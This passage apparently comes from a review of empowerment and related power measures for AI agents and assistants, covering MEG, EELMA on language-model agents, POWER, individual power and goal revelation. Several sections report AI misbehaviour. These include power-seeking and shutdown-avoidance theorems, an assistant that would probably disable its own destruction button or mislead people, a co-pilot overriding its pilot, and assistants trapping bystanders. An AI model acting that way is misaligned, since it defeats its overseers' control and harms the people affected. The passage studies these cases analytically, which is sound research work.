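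The answer changes if the proposal refers to effective empowerment. The thermostat always responds to a reading in the same way, so its effective empowerment is zero and, under the proposal, it is not an agent. The same is true of any other deterministic system, including the mouse that always finds the cheese. If the thermostat's contacts wear out and the heater does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, effective empowerment rises to 0.21 bits per step, and this fault makes the thermostat qualify as an agent. The proposal is therefore much more plausible with the maximum than with effective empowerment.

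Even then, it leaves out purpose. If someone rewired the thermostat to turn the heater on whenever the last digit of the temperature is odd, it would still respond to what it senses, and the heater could still influence the readings, so the thermostat would count as an agent. But its MEG with respect to keeping the room near the right temperature would fall from 1 bit per decision, the maximum, to about 0.

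### The observer's choices

The rewired thermostat could also be said to have a goal, which is to have the heater on when the digit is odd. With respect to that utility function, its MEG is 1 bit per decision. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes only avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which outcomes are included, and an agent may get a low score if it pursues one that was left out.

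In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In a simple maze, all three goals predict the same run. On Dennett's view, several descriptions can be equally valid if they all predict well. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a measure based on this view measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

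Some of their counterexamples are less convincing. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so random wandering is as good a strategy as any, and they conclude that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese. MEG is 0 for every behaviour in this maze, which seems right. It is also 0 for their mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, provided the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up.

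The point about competing descriptions is harder to answer, and it also applies to empowerment, though less strongly. Empowerment depends on the choice of sensor and horizon, but once those are fixed, the agent's body and the world determine its value. MEG also requires a set of candidate goals. This makes empowerment attractive when an agent's goals are unknown, as long as a high value isn't taken as evidence of a goal.

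### Testing language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to language models that play text-based games, browse websites and use software tools. Benchmarks for such agents usually require people to write tasks and define success. Song and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment could serve as a proxy for general capability without this work. They measured effective empowerment, using the agent's next action $a$ and the state $s_*$ at a random later time:

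$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s_*\mid s,a)}{p(s_*\mid s)}\right].$$

Simply counting which actions lead to which states works badly with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Their method, EELMA, uses neural networks to turn each piece of text into a short list of numbers. One network, $\phi$, handles the present observation $o$, with or without the action, and another, $\psi$, handles the future observation $o_*$. Training is contrastive, meaning that the networks learn to give the real future a higher score than futures from other runs. The score comes to approximate how much likelier this future is after the present observation and action than it is in general. A second score does the same without the action. Subtracting one from the other leaves what the action adds:

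$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o,a)^{\top}\psi(o_*)-\phi(o)^{\top}\psi(o_*)\right].$$

Song and colleagues checked the method in a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values, which is 1 if both put the states in the same order, was between 0.80 and 0.94. Varied wording was still a problem in the puzzle, where the average estimate fell from 0.22 bits to 0.03 when another language model rephrased the observations. The directly calculated value was 0.30.

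In both games, agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

The results were less consistent in WebArena, a benchmark of working websites modelled on real ones, where Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three domains (GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of an online shop). The fourth domain, Shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with so few points. Five simpler measures,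 such as the variety of states visited, did even worse.

The reward in these comparisons was also lower when an agent took more steps. On Reddit, rankings by success rate alone and by effective empowerment differed. o3 completed the most tasks, at 17%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini. But it had the lowest effective empowerment, at 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

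An agent can also get a high empowerment estimate by doing something irrelevant to its task. Qwen did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much effective empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In 41% of its runs it had left the test site, usually for the real Reddit, and its browsing there raised the estimate.

Song and colleagues found something similar when they compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail tasks, effective empowerment fell with size. All three models succeeded in only 3–7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. The estimate may still be correct, because an agent that can determine which error message appears does control what it observes, and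 empowerment counts that like any other influence.

Effective empowerment can still help identify moments when an agent gains control. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could start its tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which reflects estimation error because the true value can't be negative. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to monitor agents for gains in access, but note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. GPT-4o needed to log in to do its tasks, but an agent that wanted access for its own sake could get the same score.

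EELMA's estimator never uses the agents' goals, and Song and colleagues describe the measure as goal-agnostic, but the agents received goals that varied from run to run. In the earlier example of a room with four doors, an agent that always takes the door named in its instructions has an effective empowerment of 0 bits if the instructions never change. If they name each door equally often, it has 2 bits, although it is equally capable in both cases. EELMA's results therefore partly reflect how varied the goals were and how reliably the agents turned different goals into different outcomes. This is close to goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal someone pursues and what happens next.

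The die-rolling agent from the earlier example scores just as high as an agent with a goal. Looking further ahead helps tell them apart, because an agent that keeps acting at random soon undoes the effect of any one action, while an agent with a goal builds on it. This may explain why effective empowerment often tracked reward.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. In WebArena, none of the three OpenAI models completed more than 17% of the tasks in any domain, so the results may not carry over to agents that complete most of their tasks. For an agent that reliably reaches every goal it receives, the score would depend largely on how varied those goals are.

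## Influence compared with the ability to reach goals

An AI assistant usually has to work out what someone wants before it can help. This is difficult because people change their minds and often act against their own aims. An assistant that guesses wrong can do harm. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an AI should raise a person's empowerment and let the person decide how to use it. The proposal assumes that people with more influence over their surroundings can also reach more of their goals.

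### Assistance without guessing goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an early proposal by Salge and Polani, from 2017, to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules about empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. In 2020, Du and colleagues built an assistant whose reward included the variety of states the human could end up in, which is easier to compute than channel capacity.

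In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the human's effective empowerment, now and in the future. The assistant must observe the human's actions but doesn't need a model of the human's goals. They tested it with simulated humans in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it tried to infer the human's reward, and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. The lead was smaller in the other two kitchens. In one of them, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

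Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the human's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting less, and let $J$ be the human's expected reward, averaged over all the rewards the human might care about. Then

$$J\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $e\approx 2.718$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably the human chooses better actions over worse ones. The proof has two steps. Over a long enough horizon, an action predicts the eventual state only through what it reveals about the human's goal. And actions reveal a goal only if some of them serve it better than others, which means that the human can do something about it.

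The theorem makes the strong assumption that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. If every arrangement of the dust is as likely to matter as any other state, influence over the dust is valuable by assumption. Myers and colleagues note that other reward distributions would require a correction term favouring the states that are more likely to matter, and an assistant would need to know something about human goals to calculate it.

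The theorem also requires a long horizon and a world in which the human can eventually reach every state. In such a world the effect of a single action usually fades over time, so a longer horizon tends to shrink the empowerment on which the guarantee depends. Because the theorem guarantees only a minimum reward, an assistant that raises empowerment raises that minimum, but not necessarily the reward the human receives.

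Myers and colleagues themselves give an example of empowerment conflicting with a goal. Having a child gives a family fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop families from having children.

### Saving and spending

Cannell (2022), in the LessWrong forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, went further and argued that an AI that empowers people would be doing what they need whatever their values are, and would not need a detailed model of those values. Cannell's reason was that money, health and knowledge help with nearly any long-term goal, so plans for very different goals tend to begin with gaining power. Cannell added that values change over time, so an AI that kept to today's values could do lasting damage.

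The replies focused on what happens after someone has gained power. Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, and might try to make them want only power. The commenter JenniferRM asked what it would do with someone who wanted to give up power altogether. Another commenter cited an experiment by Du and colleagues with a lunar-landing game, in which an AI co-pilot received a reward that included the human pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

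Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would give the most empowerment. This seems right about the lander, but a longer horizon makes the problem with spending worse, because there is always more time for savings to be useful. Cannell accepted that an AI seeking only empowerment would always prefer long-term options to short-term enjoyment, and suggested that it learn people's short-term wishes directly. The AI would then have to infer goals again, though only short-term ones.

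Another objection in the same discussion was that empowerment includes control that nobody can use. In the example given, a box encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different future, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they can't tell which action leads to which future. Cannell's post raises a similar problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity counts that money as within your reach, although you could never work out the sequence. Cannell proposes counting only the actions that someone could realistically choose, which requires a model of how people think.

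### Measures that average over goals

Another way to measure power is to ask how well an agent could do at many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues represent each goal by a reward function $R$, which assigns a reward to every state. Their measure, POWER, is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

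Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose among $k$ places and stay in the one it picks, POWER is the expected value of the largest of $k$ random numbers, which is $k/(k+1)$. With two places, POWER is 2/3 and empowerment is 1 bit. With four, POWER is 4/5 and empowerment is 2 bits. Empowerment keeps growing as places are added, but POWER levels off because one more place is rarely better than the best of the existing ones.

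Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose going right offers a copy of everything that going left offers, and something more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a reward function that makes right better. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. The same reasoning applies in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, because being shut down leaves it with a single option.

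These theorems describe optimal agents, but real agents learn imperfectly. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. The theorems support Cannell's premise that power is useful for most goals. However, they concern agents that gain power on the way to a goal, so they do not imply that an assistant that only maximises power would help anyone reach one. POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

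Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed a measure specifically for assistants. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals and ignores people's mistakes. Their alternative, individual power, begins with a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. For each goal $g$, the AI estimates $C(s,g)$, the probability that the person would reach $g$ from state $s$ if they pursued it, reduced for delay. Individual power is

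$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

Someone who is certain to reach whichever of $k$ goals they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2, gives less weight to goals the person is less likely to reach. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that are certain to be reached give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits.

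Because $C$ comes from a model of how people behave, more options can lower individual power. Suppose someone picks from a menu of $k$ options and chooses the one they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Individual power is highest at about $k=(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, it peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options it falls to 1.5 bits, because the person gets what they want 17% of the time. Empowerment, which doesn't account for mistakes, would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits. For the same reason, an AI that increases individual power will sometimes ask people to confirm an order. It asks once if people make mistakes 10% of the time and delay does little harm.

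An assistant with this objective may still behave in unwelcome ways. According to Heitzig and Potham, it would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if this helped them coordinate.

### From individual power to empowerment

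Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the two approaches through goal revelation, $I(G;\xi)$, where $G$ is the person's goal and $\xi$ is the course of events. They proved that

$$B\ \le\ I(G;\xi)\ \le\ I(A\to\xi)\ \le\ \mathfrak{E},$$

where $B$ is a floor calculated from individual power, $I(A\to\xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to events, and $\mathfrak{E}$ is the person's empowerment when they can respond to what they see. All the quantities refer to the same starting state.

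The floor comes from imagining an observer who sees which goal the person reached and guesses that this was the one they wanted. If there are $N$ equally likely goals and no course of events achieves two of them, the observer is wrong with a probability of at most $P_e=1-2^{I_h}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty a guess this good can leave:

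$$B=\max\!\big(0,\ \log_2 N-H(P_e)-P_e\log_2(N-1)\big).$$

When $P_e$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, $(N-1)/N$, the formula uses that rate instead.

The next inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions, which may also contain randomness unrelated to the goal. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way of acting.

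Individual power itself is not part of the chain and can be larger than empowerment. Suppose someone wants a lamp on or off and has the earlier switch, which works 90% of the time. With $\zeta=1$, which the theorem allows, individual power is $\log_2(0.9+0.9)=0.85$ bits, while empowerment and the floor are both 0.53 bits.

The chain guarantees nothing in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot that decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is seven toggles that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one toggle or none, which gives eight distinguishable results, so empowerment is $3\log_2 8=9$ bits. The second set moves the person to any of the four goals. The person can reach one goal at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible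 courses of events, so empowerment is $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits.

| Controls that work | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of reaching each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Goals | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the toggles and block every goal. The gap grows without limit as one adds toggles or steps. But the example depends on the toggles being worthless. The board would be useful if the person wanted to make patterns with them. Myers and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that every state might matter equally.

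Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high when a person never reaches their goal. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a control for each, which works 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure for both. The outcome identifies the goal 90% of the time, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps using the controls as before, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal as often as before. But the success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor from 0.53 bits to zero.

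Empowerment stays at 0.9 bits too. This seems reasonable with only two controls, since the person would soon notice the swap and use the other control. But empowerment would also be high with the encrypting box, where nobody could learn the right controls. Individual power distinguishes the two cases, provided that the AI's model of the person correctly predicts whether they will adapt.

These examples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same state was best by both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and by both revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

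Picking states at random would give agreement only 2% of the time, so the first figure shows more agreement than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The misses were also small. On average, the state with the most revelation had higher empowerment than 98% of the states in its environment. But the simulations favoured agreement because they contained no irrelevant toggles or swapped wires. Even in these simulations, the rankings agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes, as there usually are outside a simulation.

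### Effects on bystanders

Even an assistant that succeeds in helping one person can take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in grid worlds of 5 by 5 cells containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's loss as

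$$D_B=J_B(\text{random assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps, added up over the whole run. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive, however small it is.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways, to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The share of layouts in which a bystander lost empowerment ranged from 27% to 96%.

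| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and one stopped on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. For the two stronger assistants, the difference between the objectives was far too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random and planned around it, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Maximising empowerment was safer for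 bystanders in these worlds, but it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts.

An assistant could also take the bystander into account directly. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula that protects whoever has the least. If that protection is set strong enough, no gain in power for a given number of other people can justify taking away one person's last bit of choice.

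### Choosing the goals

The best argument for empowerment over these measures, as over MEG, is that it needs no list of goals. POWER requires a distribution over reward functions, and individual power and goal revelation require a set of possible goals. If the list leaves out what someone wants, a high score does not guarantee that they can get it. In the toggle example, a person who wanted to make patterns would be worse off with the robot that made all four listed goals attainable.

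Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI could end up with a convenient but inaccurate set of goals, and so overestimate how much power people have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI with this objective could influence which goals are chosen to make its score easier to raise.

Empowerment only partly avoids the need for a list of goals, because it still depends on the choice of sensor. If the sensor does not register the toggles, the board gives no empowerment. If the list of goals includes all 512 courses of events that the board can produce, the board's individual power is also 9 bits. A designer who knows nothing about what people want could use such a list, but individual power would then favour the toggles too.
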